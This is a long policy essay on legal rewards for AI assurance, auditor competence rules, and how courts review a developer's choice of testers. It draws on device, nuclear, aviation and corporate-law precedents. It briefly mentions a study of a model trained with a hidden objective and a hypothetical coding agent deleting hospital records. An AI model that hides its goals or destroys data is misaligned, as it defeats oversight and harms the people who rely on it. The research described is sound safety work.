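Even a valid state protection may not help a developer sued in another state. Suppose California had enacted the March 2025 defense, and a certified coding agent deleted the records of a hospital in Arizona. A company that regularly sells a product in a state can generally be sued there if the product causes harm there. Arizona courts usually start from the law of the place of injury, and the federal constitution generally allows a state to apply its own law to harm within its borders. The hospital's claim would therefore probably go ahead under Arizona law, with the certificate treated as ordinary evidence.

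California has about 12 percent of the US population. If claims arose in proportion to population, complete immunity there would remove only about 12 percent of a national developer's exposure. In Connecticut, it would remove about 1 percent.

A developer could extend the protection somewhat by writing California law into its contracts. This might bind the hospital, but not a patient who never signed anything and was harmed because the records were missing.

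A state's evidence rules are even less likely than its defenses to apply in other courts, because courts generally use their own evidence rules. Federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Evidence even when state law governs the claim, though they usually apply state law to the effect of a presumption. In a federal case under California law, a developer could therefore have relied on the April 2025 presumption, but the clause that California actually enacted may not help it. The judge would decide whether the audit was relevant under the federal rules, and would probably reach the same answer as under the clause.

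### State constitutions and lost claims

Many state constitutions guarantee access to the courts or a remedy for injury, and some judges have used these clauses to strike down limits on liability. Arizona's constitution, among the strictest, provides that the right to recover damages for injuries "shall never be abrogated" and generally prohibits statutory limits on the amount.

In Florida, the legislature can't abolish a long-established right to sue unless it provides a reasonable alternative or shows an overpowering public need. Workers' compensation is the usual example of an acceptable alternative, since injured workers give up lawsuits but receive payments without having to prove fault. A scheme like Ball's has no compensation fund, so it would be difficult to defend as providing a reasonable alternative. Its supporters would have to argue that better safety is itself the alternative,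 but better safety offers little to someone already hurt.

Ohio's constitution prohibits laws that limit the amount of damages for wrongful death. H.B. 628 sets no maximum amount, so its sponsors could argue that the prohibition doesn't apply. A bereaved family might answer that the bill's presumption limits their damages to zero because they can hardly ever overcome it. The Ohio Supreme Court struck down a broad package of liability limits in 1999 but upheld a narrower set in 2007, so how it would rule on H.B. 628 is hard to predict.

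California's constitution has no comparable guarantee of a remedy, and the state's supreme court upheld a cap on some medical malpractice damages in 1985. The first version of SB 813 would therefore have had a better chance of being upheld in California than in Arizona or Florida. Weak benefits, such as a rule that makes evidence of an audit admissible, avoid most of these problems everywhere because they don't take away anyone's claim.

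### Relief from state law as the reward

Congress can offer developers relief from any state's laws, while a state can offer relief only from its own. This is because federal law overrides conflicting state law, an effect called preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state AI rules if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. An opt-in certification scheme could offer the same reward, so that certified developers would answer to one federal standard while the rest remained subject to every state's rules.

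American banks already make a choice of this kind. A bank may take a state or federal charter, and federal law frees federally chartered banks from state laws that significantly interfere with their powers. Medical devices are a closer comparison for protection from lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many injury claims under state law. Devices that reach the market through a much quicker review generally get no such protection. According to figures the Court cited, FDA officials spent an average of about 1,200 hours on each demanding review and 20 on each quick one.

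Congress would have to say which state laws a certificate displaces. Relief from state safety statutes would spare developers overlapping reporting and audit rules, but people could still sue them for negligence. Relief from state tort law would be worth much more to developers, but it would again raise the question of whether they would take less care. Because it would apply in all 50 states, developers would also value it more than immunity in California alone.

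Relief from state AI laws can't reward certification if Congress gives it to every developer. The FRONTIER Act would displace some of those laws for all developers, whether or not they had satisfied an IVO. A later Congress that wanted developers to volunteer for certification would then have less to offer them.

Private certification would also complicate this kind of preemption. If an IVO's certificate automatically freed a developer from New York's law, a private body would be deciding whether a state's law applied. The horseracing cases suggest that a federal agency should make that decision itself and be able to refuse a certificate that the IVO recommends. The agency would also need the power to withdraw a certificate, and a developer that lost one would need time to comply with the state laws it had been exempt from.

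## Who decides that assurance staff are competent

A legislature that can reward an assurance process must also decide who is competent to carry it out. Assurance staff may work for the developer or for an outside auditor. If they aren't competent, a developer can have complete records of tests that would never have found a fault.

The International Atomic Energy Agency defines competence as putting skills and knowledge into practice to do a job effectively and efficiently "to an established standard". The definition appears in *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022), guidance for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses British nuclear sites. Competence is specific to a job, so someone may be competent to test whether a model helps hackers but not whether it helps people make a biological virus.

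A credential, such as a degree or a professional certificate, is imperfect evidence of competence, since some people who have one can't do the job and others can do it without one. Independence means having no stake in the result. Authority is the power to act on the result, for example by delaying a launch. In the case of the hospital that lost its records, the developer's testers may have been competent, but they lacked the authority to stop managers from dropping the crucial test to save a week, so better-qualified testers might not have saved the records.

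A regulator can require reviewers to have expertise without requiring any of them to be independent. FDA's old quality rule for medical devices required every design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) dropped that explicit requirement to give companies more flexibility in using their staff, though FDA still calls independent review important. Reviews must now include representatives of the departments concerned and other specialists, all chosen by the manufacturer.

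### Qualifications listed in the law

Some laws specify the qualifications a person must have. Article 15 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which covers medical devices, requires each manufacturer to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance". That person must have one of the following:

- a degree or equivalent in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science, plus at least one year's experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices;
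- four years' experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices.

Makers of custom devices can instead rely on someone with two years' experience in a relevant field of manufacturing. Small and very small companies may use an outsider, who must be "permanently and continuously at their disposal".

The person must ensure that the company properly checks devices before release, keeps its technical documents up to date, monitors devices after sale and reports serious incidents. The company may not disadvantage the person for doing these duties properly. This protection supports the person's authority, but the article does not expressly let the person veto a release.

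An inspector can verify a diploma and an employment history in an afternoon, and a company can't give the job to someone who has neither. But the qualifications listed in Article 15 are a rough guide to ability. A law graduate with a year's experience in quality management could take the post at a company that makes pacemakers. This is fairly reasonable, because the job is mostly making sure that checks, documents and reports are in order. The article doesn't list qualifications for the engineers who test the pacemakers.

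In December 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the list of specific criteria with a requirement for only "requisite expertise in the field of medical devices", according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. Small companies would need access to someone with this expertise, but not permanent access. The memorandum gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected date for the EU to adopt the measure.

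The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is mainly about cost. Small and medium-sized companies make up about 90 percent of the industry, and the Commission fears that burdensome rules lead some of them to delay or withdraw devices. The change shows that a list of qualifications can become a burden even in an industry with established careers and relevant university degrees. Because the proposal is mainly about cost, the change is not evidence that the listed qualifications failed to protect patients.

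### A result that the company must achieve

The law can instead require a result and let the company decide how to achieve it. Britain's standard license conditions for nuclear sites include one on competence, which is reproduced in ONR's *Licence Condition 12*, an inspection guide from January 2026. The condition requires the site operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements to ensure that only suitably qualified and experienced persons" do work that may affect safety.

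The operator writes its own definition of "suitably qualified and experienced", as the condition doesn't mention degrees or years of experience. The operator also identifies the jobs to which the definition applies. These include jobs away from the machinery, such as designing the plant, writing its safety case or sitting on the company's board, because mistakes there can introduce weaknesses that nobody notices for years. Under a similar rule for AI, the managers who dropped the test of the coding agent might have had to show that they were competent to make safety decisions.

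The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines the operator's system for deciding who is competent. Unlike regulators in some other countries, it does not examine individual workers or authorize the engineers at reactor control desks. Inspectors may check that each safety job has written competence requirements and that training and assessment records are current. They may also ask the operator to show how it decides that a particular employee or contractor is ready. Then they can walk around the plant with staff, ask them to explain their jobs, and compare the answers with the written descriptions.

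The operator can excuse someone from training but should still assess that person to the same or an equivalent standard. Someone who doesn't yet meet every requirement may do restricted duties or work under closer supervision. The people who judge their colleagues' competence must be competent to do so. The operator remains ultimately responsible for work done by contractors.

The most safety-critical jobs get more scrutiny. The operator must assess and then formally appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise certain operations, and must reauthorize them periodically. If ONR notifies the operator that it considers one of them unfit, the operator must remove that person from the role. ONR can also require the operator to submit parts of its competence system for approval, and the operator can't change the approved parts without ONR's consent.

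### A requirement that the company sets for itself

Under the most flexible kind of rule, the company decides what competence a job requires, makes sure its staff meet that requirement, and keeps records. The main example is clause 6.2 of ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical devices. AABB's *FDA Implements Quality Management System Regulation for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA's new quality rule, which incorporates the standard, took effect in February 2026. American device makers are therefore now legally required to follow the clause.

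Greenlight Guru's *Understanding ISO 13485 Training and Competency Requirements*, a guide from a company that sells quality management software, quotes the text. The manufacturer must document how it establishes competence. It must also:

1. determine what competence is necessary for work that affects product quality;
2. provide training, or take other action, to achieve or maintain that competence;
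3. evaluate whether the action worked;
4. make sure that staff understand why their work matters;
5. keep records of education, training, skills and experience.

A note adds that the method of checking whether training worked should be proportionate to the risk of the job. A short quiz might be enough for someone who packs bandages but not for someone who tests infusion pumps.

The same approach applies to consultants. FDA says that a manufacturer must work out what it needs from a consultant and assess whether the consultant can provide it. An AI developer under a similar rule would have to do the same before hiring an outside testing firm, and could not rely on the firm's reputation alone.

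Clause 6.2 begins with a general standard: staff "shall be competent on the basis of appropriate education, training, skills and experience". If a manufacturer let anyone with an hour's training test infusion pumps, an inspector could object that this was not appropriate. Without that standard, a company could comply by setting a very low requirement and meeting it. But most of the clause concerns the company's own procedure, and it is much easier for an inspector to show that a training record is missing than that a requirement is too low.

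The choice of rule can decide who gets hired. Suppose a developer needs someone to lead its tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon. One candidate is a lawyer with a year's experience in AI compliance who has never run such a test. The other has no degree but has run these tests well for three years. The table applies rules modeled on the three texts to both candidates, with AI experience in place of medical device experience.

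| Rule | Lawyer | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Degree plus one year, or four years' experience | Qualifies | Is a year short |
| Must be able to do the job | Does not qualify | Qualifies, if the developer can show the tester's ability |
| Company's own rule: a degree | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
| Company's own rule: two years of testing | Does not qualify | Qualifies |

The first row is a little unfair to the EU, which wrote its list for a compliance job, not a testing job. A list written for testers would do better, but writing one requires knowing which qualifications good testers have.

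### Competence rules for outside AI auditors

California's SB 813, in the enacted text that GovBuddy reproduces, requires the Government Operations Agency to consider whether an IVO employs or otherwise engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise". The law doesn't say what expertise is sufficient. Applicants must submit qualifications that demonstrate their competence. In its procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, the agency must consider, among other matters, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence.

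The agency will have to supply the detail, perhaps as a list of qualifications. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is a sensible way to find people who understand the work, but it means developers' employees will help decide who is competent to audit developers.

The agency also has less time than the statute allows. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on September 18, 2026, that moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 1, 2028, to May 1, 2027, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The same summary describes a companion law, AB 1405, that will bar unregistered auditors from conducting covered AI audits starting in January 2029. To register, auditors must disclose any relevant certifications or accreditations and provide a standard operating procedure. Customers can then compare auditors'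 credentials, but disclosure alone doesn't establish competence.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for such certifiers. The certifier must define the competence needed for each part of its work, in both AI and auditing, and make sure its staff have it. This resembles clause 6.2 of the device standard, except that here the certifier sets the requirement.

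The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also requires independent evaluators of the most capable models to have significant expertise in the relevant risk, skill and experience in testing models, and the ability to keep sensitive information secure. The developer chooses evaluators that it thinks meet these requirements.

### Competence rules for the developer's own staff

Neither SB 813 nor SB 53 sets a competence requirement for the people who test a developer's models before an audit. Because a covered audit is limited to what state law requires, an auditor may have no direct reason to ask whether those testers are competent. If the developer had promised competent testers in its safety framework, the auditor could ask, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow that framework.

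The EU Code's competence requirements apply to a developer's internal evaluation teams as well as external evaluators. A team must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk it is testing for, so software engineers could not assess biological risks alone. The Code gives examples of suitable backgrounds, such as a doctorate or several years' work in a relevant field, but also accepts equivalent experience. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves more to the developer, which decides what competence its staff need, makes sure they have it and keeps evidence of it.

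| Text | Whose staff | Who fills in the detail |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Outside auditors seeking IVO status | State agency |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Outside certifiers | The certifier, within the standard's requirements |
| EU Code, external evaluations | Outside evaluators | Developer |
| EU Code, internal evaluations | The developer's evaluation teams | Developer, guided by examples |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organization's own staff | Developer |

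Outside auditors generally face closer scrutiny of their competence than developers' own testers do. This is a weakness because auditors rely heavily on developers' tests. An excellent auditor can confirm that a developer ran every planned test, but the results may still be worthless if the testers didn't know how to elicit the model's capabilities.

### The skills that assessors need

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, developed a procedure for outside assessors and tried it on two real systems. One was a tool for labeling business documents that a large private company had developed but abandoned before deploying it. The other was a tool, still being tested, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, with different questions for different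 roles, such as designer, manager and user. They then asked six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance to comment on the procedure.

Their main finding about skills was that assessors need judgment and flexibility. Assessors have to rephrase questions for people without technical backgrounds, decide whom to concentrate on at each stage of a project, and adapt definitions to the organization while still following the procedure. One user of the housing tool found the questions so far from their normal way of thinking that they doubted they had helped. An assessor who understood the software but couldn't explain the questions would have learned little from that person.

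Managers pushed for the document tool because they wanted to show that the company was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. The developers didn't consult the intended users enough, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". A technical test would probably have missed this problem. The assessors found it by asking people about decisions made before there was a model to test.

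The experts disagreed about how much an assessor's skill would affect the results. Two didn't think the procedure was prone to errors, partly because they expected assurance professionals to be able to correct mistakes. Three thought errors could come from gaps in assessors' skills or from inconsistent judgments, and one of them warned such errors could be "quite severe" for a risky system. Kim and colleagues conclude that training and certification for assessors should cover practical skills such as rephrasing questions.

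This is a small study, and the researchers recruited experts through professional contacts and referrals. They did the trial assessments themselves, so they could not test whether people with particular qualifications do better work. One funder was a university center sponsored by PwC, a firm that sells assurance services and might benefit if assurance became a certified profession. Neither system they assessed was a frontier model, and one expert thought the procedure was less suitable for general-purpose AI. Still, the study suggests that California's phrase "sufficient technical expertise" is too narrow, especially for auditors who will examine a company's internal controls and need to interview the people who operate them.

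The UK government has started to address the lack of a recognized AI assurance profession. In September 2025, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance. The department planned to bring together interested organizations to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support professional certification or registration. If this produces a respected qualification, legislators elsewhere could refer to it in their laws. The work concerns outside assessors, but developers could use the same framework when they hire assurance staff.

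### The case for letting developers choose

Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and many of them learned on the job. The work also changes quickly, so someone who was good at testing chatbots in 2023 may have had no experience with agents that run commands on their own for hours. A statute that required a particular degree or five years' experience would exclude some of the best candidates, and legislators would have to keep revising it. Nor is there an established license for AI evaluators that it could require instead.

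The EU Code allows for this shortage. A developer may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitably qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. A strict list of qualifications would make such failed searches more common.

Developers also know more than outsiders about how their systems work. One expert in the study, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organization they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. This argument is about who should do the assessment, but it also applies to choosing assessors, because the developer knows which parts of its model are unusual and what a tester must understand to examine them.

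Leaving the choice to developers can also make them more responsible for it. If the law requires only a listed degree, a developer whose tester missed an obvious danger can answer that the tester had the degree, whereas a developer that chose its own requirement has to defend it.

### The case for a common minimum

A developer that wants to launch quickly has a reason to choose testers who seldom object. It could also write the job requirements to fit an available employee, perhaps because someone better would cost more. If the law required only that the developer follow its own requirements, its records would show full compliance.

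Company-set requirements are also hard to compare. One developer might require the leader of its biological tests to have worked in a laboratory, while another might accept a two-day course. If a legislature gives both the same protection in court, the second developer gets it for less work, and people injured by its model have a harder case to win even though the testing was weaker. A customer or judge who sees the two certificates may not know that the requirements differ.

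The British nuclear system shows that companies can define competence for very dangerous work, but it depends on a strong regulator. Operators can't run a site without a license, and ONR inspects sites and can have an unfit supervisor removed. American frontier developers don't need a license, and California's agency will supervise auditors but not developers' testers. If a legislature copied the nuclear condition's wording without those powers, developers would largely judge their own compliance, at least until a court or regulator reviewed an appointment.

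A common minimum for a few important jobs would meet much of this objection without setting requirements for every job. A law could require a developer to name the person who approves its tests for dangerous capabilities, and to have a certifier approve the requirements for that job before filling it. This would make it harder for the developer to tailor the requirements to a convenient candidate. The developer could still accept experience in place of a degree and choose the rest of its staff.

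Certifiers could also test people's skills. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, failed. A certifier could use a similar exercise to check a developer's testers or an auditor's staff, provided every team got the same access. Otherwise the certifier might mistake a lack of access for a lack of skill.

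## How courts and regulators review that decision

A developer that chooses its own assurance staff may later have to defend the choice to a judge, a jury or an inspector. The reviewer could apply any of three tests, listed here from the most deferential to the least:

- Good faith: did the developer honestly believe that the person was competent?
- Reasonable selection: did the developer take as much care over the choice as a sensible company would have?
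- Fresh judgment: in the reviewer's own opinion, was the person competent?

Suppose a developer puts a machine-learning researcher in charge of assessing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. She has tested models for hacking skills for three years and designs good experiments, but she has no training in biology. She gives the model written biology questions, it scores badly, and she approves the release. She doesn't test whether the model can help a beginner work out why a laboratory procedure failed, because she doesn't know how much that matters. The model is good at this. A year later, a customer uses that help to make a toxin, and 12 people are hospitalized.

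### Directors who rely on experts

Company directors can't check every report they receive, so corporate law protects them when they rely on other people's work. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. This protection extends to reports from anyone else if the company selected the person with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence. Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are Delaware corporations.

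On a natural reading, the section sets an easier test for relying on employees than on outside experts. If the researcher is an employee, the directors need only rely on her report in good faith, but if she works for an outside firm, someone must also have chosen her carefully. A board would not be acting in good faith if it knew she couldn't do the job or deliberately avoided finding out. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) calls good faith the most important and trickiest requirement.

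The Delaware Supreme Court applied the section in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), after Disney gave its departing president a severance package worth about $140 million. The board had relied on an outside pay consultant, who later wished he had made a spreadsheet of what the package could cost. The court held that shareholders would have to allege specific facts to overcome the directors' protection. They could allege, for example, that the directors hadn't really relied on the consultant, that the directors were to blame for a careless choice of consultant, or that the board had overlooked something so obvious that it was grossly negligent regardless of the consultant's advice. The complaint alleged no such facts, and the consultant's later regret was not enough.

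The State of Delaware defends its deference to directors by arguing that rational shareholders would not want directors to fear being second-guessed over honest but risky decisions. Delaware courts therefore usually intervene over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence. National Law Review's *Does California Require "Reasonable Care" In A Board's Selection Of An Expert?* (2023) mentions a debate over whether similar deference extends to a board's choice of expert. If it does, the requirement to select experts with reasonable care would be weaker than it sounds.

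This reasoning doesn't transfer well to AI safety. Shareholders profit when a risky decision turns out well, and they can sell their shares if they dislike how the board makes decisions. The 12 people in the hospital had no such choice and didn't share in the profits. Section 141(e) also protects individual directors, mainly against claims by or for the company and its shareholders, so it would give the developer itself no defense against the patients' claims.

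Even directors are not fully protected. The law firm Skadden (2014) warned that, under a footnote in the Delaware decision *Rural Metro*, a court might spare conscientious directors from paying damages and still find that they had breached their duty. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* says that Delaware's Court of Chancery reserves full protection for directors with no personal interest in the transaction, and criticizes that limitation. An AI statute could adopt the same limitation, because a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to be satisfied with an undemanding assessor and so deserves less deference.

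### Careless choice of a contractor

Outside corporate law, most states let injured strangers sue a company for choosing a contractor carelessly. In *Alonzo v. Menholt*, decided in July 2024, the Minnesota Supreme Court set out the usual rule, which comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law. A company must take reasonable care to employ "a competent and careful contractor" for work that could physically injure people if done badly.

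The case arose after a truck driver crossed the center line and seriously injured another trucker. Menholt Farms had hired a neighboring farm to haul sugar beets, and the neighbor employed the driver, who had a suspended license and several convictions for impaired driving. The neighbor had looked at the driver's license from a foot away. Menholt Farms had known the neighbor for years and never asked how he chose his drivers.

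The court said the amount of care depends on how dangerous the work is and how much skill it takes. For simple, low-risk work, a company may assume that a contractor with a good reputation is competent. For highly dangerous work that requires special skill, it may have to go to "considerable pains" to investigate. The justices split evenly on whether Menholt Farms had been careless, so its lower-court victory stood.

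Assessing biological weapons risk is extremely dangerous and specialized work, so a developer would have to investigate thoroughly before choosing an assessor. If it looked only at the researcher's record in machine learning and never asked anyone whether the job also needed a biologist, a jury could easily find the choice careless. The Minnesota rule concerns contractors, but courts apply a similar rule to hiring employees. A developer is generally responsible for its employees' carelessness at work even if it chose them carefully, so how carefully it chooses matters most when the assessor comes from outside the company.

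The patients would also have to show that their injuries resulted from what made the choice careless. If the researcher had designed the right test but copied the results into the wrong column, her ignorance of biology would have had nothing to do with the injuries. The claim over her selection would fail, although the patients could still sue over the copying error. The connection is much closer in the original example, provided the court holds the developer responsible at all for a customer's crime. North Carolina's model jury instruction, in the UNC School of Government's *Employment Relationship*, also requires proof that the contractor was incompetent when the company selected them. A developer might therefore defeat the claim if its assessor was competent when chosen but later lacked the skills to assess newer models.

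The Minnesota case is also relevant to developers that hire testing firms. The trial judge thought Menholt Farms had no duty to look into the neighbor's own hiring, because that was "one step too far removed". One appeals judge disagreed, saying a jury could treat careless hiring as evidence that the neighbor was not a careful contractor. On the trial judge's view, a developer could hire a respected testing firm without asking who would do the biology work.

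In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court made such claims easier to bring against freight brokers, companies that match cargo with truckers. An injured man had sued a broker for choosing a trucking company with a "conditional" safety rating. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules freight brokers can be held liable* (2026) explains that the justices unanimously held that federal law did not block the claim. Justice Barrett's opinion, quoted in Gen Re's *The Supreme Court Opened the Door to New Risks for Freight Brokers*, treats the claim as one about reasonable care in hiring for physically risky work. The Court left the question of what care a broker must take to state law. In a separate opinion, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that brokers should not face liability if they "ask the hard questions of the carrier", though he acknowledged that defending lawsuits could be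 expensive even for brokers that win.

A developer can also ask hard questions, but the answers will be harder to check. Federal regulators inspect and rate trucking companies, but no equivalent agency rates people who assess AI models. A court would have to decide what a sensible developer could have learned from references, past reports or a trial exercise.

### When a judge decides afresh

Under Rule 702 of the federal rules of evidence, judges decide for themselves whether to accept a witness's expertise. Before an expert witness testifies, the side calling the witness must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023) accepts expertise based on "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". It also requires the opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the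 case. It does not matter whether the party honestly believed in its expert or chose the expert carefully.

The official notes to the rule list questions that a judge may ask about a method:

1. Can anyone test it, and has anyone done so?
2. Has it been through peer review and publication?
3. How often does it give the wrong answer?
4. Do standards control how people use it?
5. Do other specialists accept it?

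The judge considers whether the expert can support the particular opinion. The notes cite a case in which a practicing doctor could not testify about which chemical had caused a man's breathing problems, because his opinion lacked a sufficient scientific basis. Similarly, a judge might let the researcher explain how she scored the answers and why the sample was large enough, but not let her say that the model would be useless in a laboratory. If the developer called her as a witness in the patients' lawsuit, a federal judge would apply the rule to her directly.

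Even when judges assess expert testimony afresh, they reject it only in exceptional cases, according to the notes. An expert can qualify through experience alone, but must explain how that experience supports the conclusion, because a judge may not simply take "the expert's word for it". The opinion has to be reliable, which is a lower standard than being correct, and experts who reach opposite conclusions may both testify. Amendments in 2023 responded to courts that had been too lenient. These courts had often let the jury decide whether an expert had enough facts, when the judge should have decided first.

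A regulator could use the five questions to examine an assessor's methods, but they would work poorly as a pass-fail test. Few tests of dangerous capabilities have a known error rate, because nobody can observe how often a model that passed would have caused a disaster. A reviewer who insisted on a known error rate might reject every available assessor. Courts also apply Rule 702 in cases where an opponent can hire a rival expert and cross-examine. Nobody inside a developer challenges the assessor this way unless the developer assigns someone to do it, so a judge's decision to admit an assessor's opinion would not show that the opinion was safe to act on without challenge.

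Small changes to the facts show where the tests diverge.

| How the developer chose the researcher | Good faith | Reasonable selection | Fresh judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted someone who would not delay the launch, and knew she lacked the skill | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| It honestly thought machine-learning skill was enough, and asked nobody | Passes | Probably fails | Fails |
| It asked two respected biologists, who wrongly said that she had learned enough | Passes | Probably passes | Fails |
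| It had biologists design the test with her and sign the conclusion | Passes | Probably passes | Team probably passes |

The third row is the hardest to judge because the developer did what anyone could reasonably ask, and the assessment was still inadequate. The developer would keep a legal benefit under a reasonable-selection test but lose it under a fresh-judgment test. The last row suggests that a statute should refer to the competence of the team, as the EU Code does.

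The burden of proof can matter as much as the test. Under Rule 702, the side that offers the expert has to persuade the judge, whereas an injured person who alleges careless selection has to prove it. If the evidence about the researcher were evenly balanced, the developer would lose a Rule 702 dispute over its expert but win a careless selection suit.

### The credit that almost nobody received

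American courts have been judging companies' programs for preventing and detecting crime since 1991, when the US Sentencing Commission's guidelines for convicted organizations took effect. A company with an effective program can receive a smaller fine. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) describes the hope that companies would see this as a strong financial reason to police themselves.

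The guidelines give each company a culpability score, which usually starts at five points, and subtract three points for an effective program. With a base fine of $10 million, reducing the score from five to two lowers the recommended range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

Yet courts gave the credit to only 11 of the 4,946 organizations they sentenced in fiscal years 1992 to 2021, or about one in 450. Grilli and colleagues report that 89.6 percent had no program. If that percentage holds for the whole group, about 500 organizations had some kind of program, and roughly one in 50 of them received the credit.

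Several things could explain the low number. More than 70 percent of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and small companies seldom have formal programs. Among those sentenced under the fine rules, 58.3 percent had their scores increased for taking part in or tolerating the crime, which is hard to reconcile with having an effective program. Prosecutors also consider a company's program when deciding whether to bring charges, so companies with good programs may seldom reach sentencing. Because the figures cover only companies whose programs failed or never existed, they can't be used to measure how often programs work.

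The number of companies at risk of losing the discount has not grown much either. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the fine rules applied in only 36 of 110 cases in fiscal year 2025, and none of those 36 companies received credit for reporting its own offense. Judges also use the same definition of a good program when they order companies to adopt one, which they did in 18 of the 110 cases (16 percent).

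Grilli and colleagues consider the wide acceptance of the guidelines' criteria to be the guidelines' greatest achievement, since companies that were never sentenced adopted programs based on them. A benefit for competent AI assurance could likewise have more influence through its definition of competence than through the benefit itself. But a developer deciding whether to pay for better assessors would notice that reviewers had almost never granted the discount. The developer would also struggle to argue that its arrangements were effective if the review took place only after a serious failure.

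### Accepting the form for the substance

Judges may also defer too readily to a company's compliance procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that companies respond to vague laws by creating visible structures, such as written policies and complaint offices, which courts come to treat as evidence that the companies obey the law. In 2011 she and several colleagues published a study of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, which found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures without examining whether they were adequate. For example, a judge might note that an employer had a grievance procedure without asking whether anyone who used it ever won.

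Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, made a related argument in 2003 about what she called cosmetic compliance. She saw little evidence that internal compliance programs reduced misconduct, and argued that they often made companies look good and lowered their liability at modest cost. Lawyers and consultants who sell such programs also benefit when more companies adopt them.

For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a folder of job descriptions and training certificates. The researcher in the example might have completed a two-day online biosecurity course, and a reviewer who checked off the certificate would learn almost nothing about whether she could recognize dangerous laboratory help.

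There are good replies to the critics. Edelman's team studied only written opinions in discrimination cases, which leaves out settlements and most cases that ended early. In another area of law, sentencing, judges turned down nearly every company that had a program. Some formal structures also have effects. In 2006 Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programs at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Programs that made particular people responsible for results were followed by the broadest increases in women and Black people in management, while training and performance reviews did much less.

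Federal prosecutors have tried to avoid the problem by examining how compliance programs operate in practice. Under Justice Department guidance, they consider whether a program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works. A reviewer could adapt this approach for assurance staff by giving less attention to certificates and more to what happened the last time an assessor objected to a launch.

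### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new aircraft design, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

For decades the FAA individually appointed the people who approved designs on its behalf. A Boeing engineer who wanted the role had to persuade the agency that he or she was qualified. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorizes a company and the company chooses the people. Boeing received its authorization in 2009. The FAA then concentrated on Boeing's procedures for choosing and managing these people, somewhat as Britain's nuclear regulator does with site operators. Boeing eventually had about 1,500 people in this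 role, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

This system failed badly with the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

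In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's in-house certifiers and said the FAA's oversight office had too few experienced engineers. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that 39 percent of the certifiers who answered an internal Boeing survey in 2016 had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

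The committee also described an early simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, a delay he considered catastrophic. Some of the company's certifiers knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. The certifiers were probably competent to understand the result. The problems were their limited independence and what the FAA was told, and better credentials would not have fixed either.

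An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should keep it, with improvements. Congress kept delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 but gave the government back some control over who does the delegated work. From 2022, the FAA had to approve each new person whom a maker of large passenger aircraft selected for its ODA unit. The act also set minimum qualifications for the people in these units, gave them access to FAA safety advisers, and made it illegal for company supervisors to interfere with their work.

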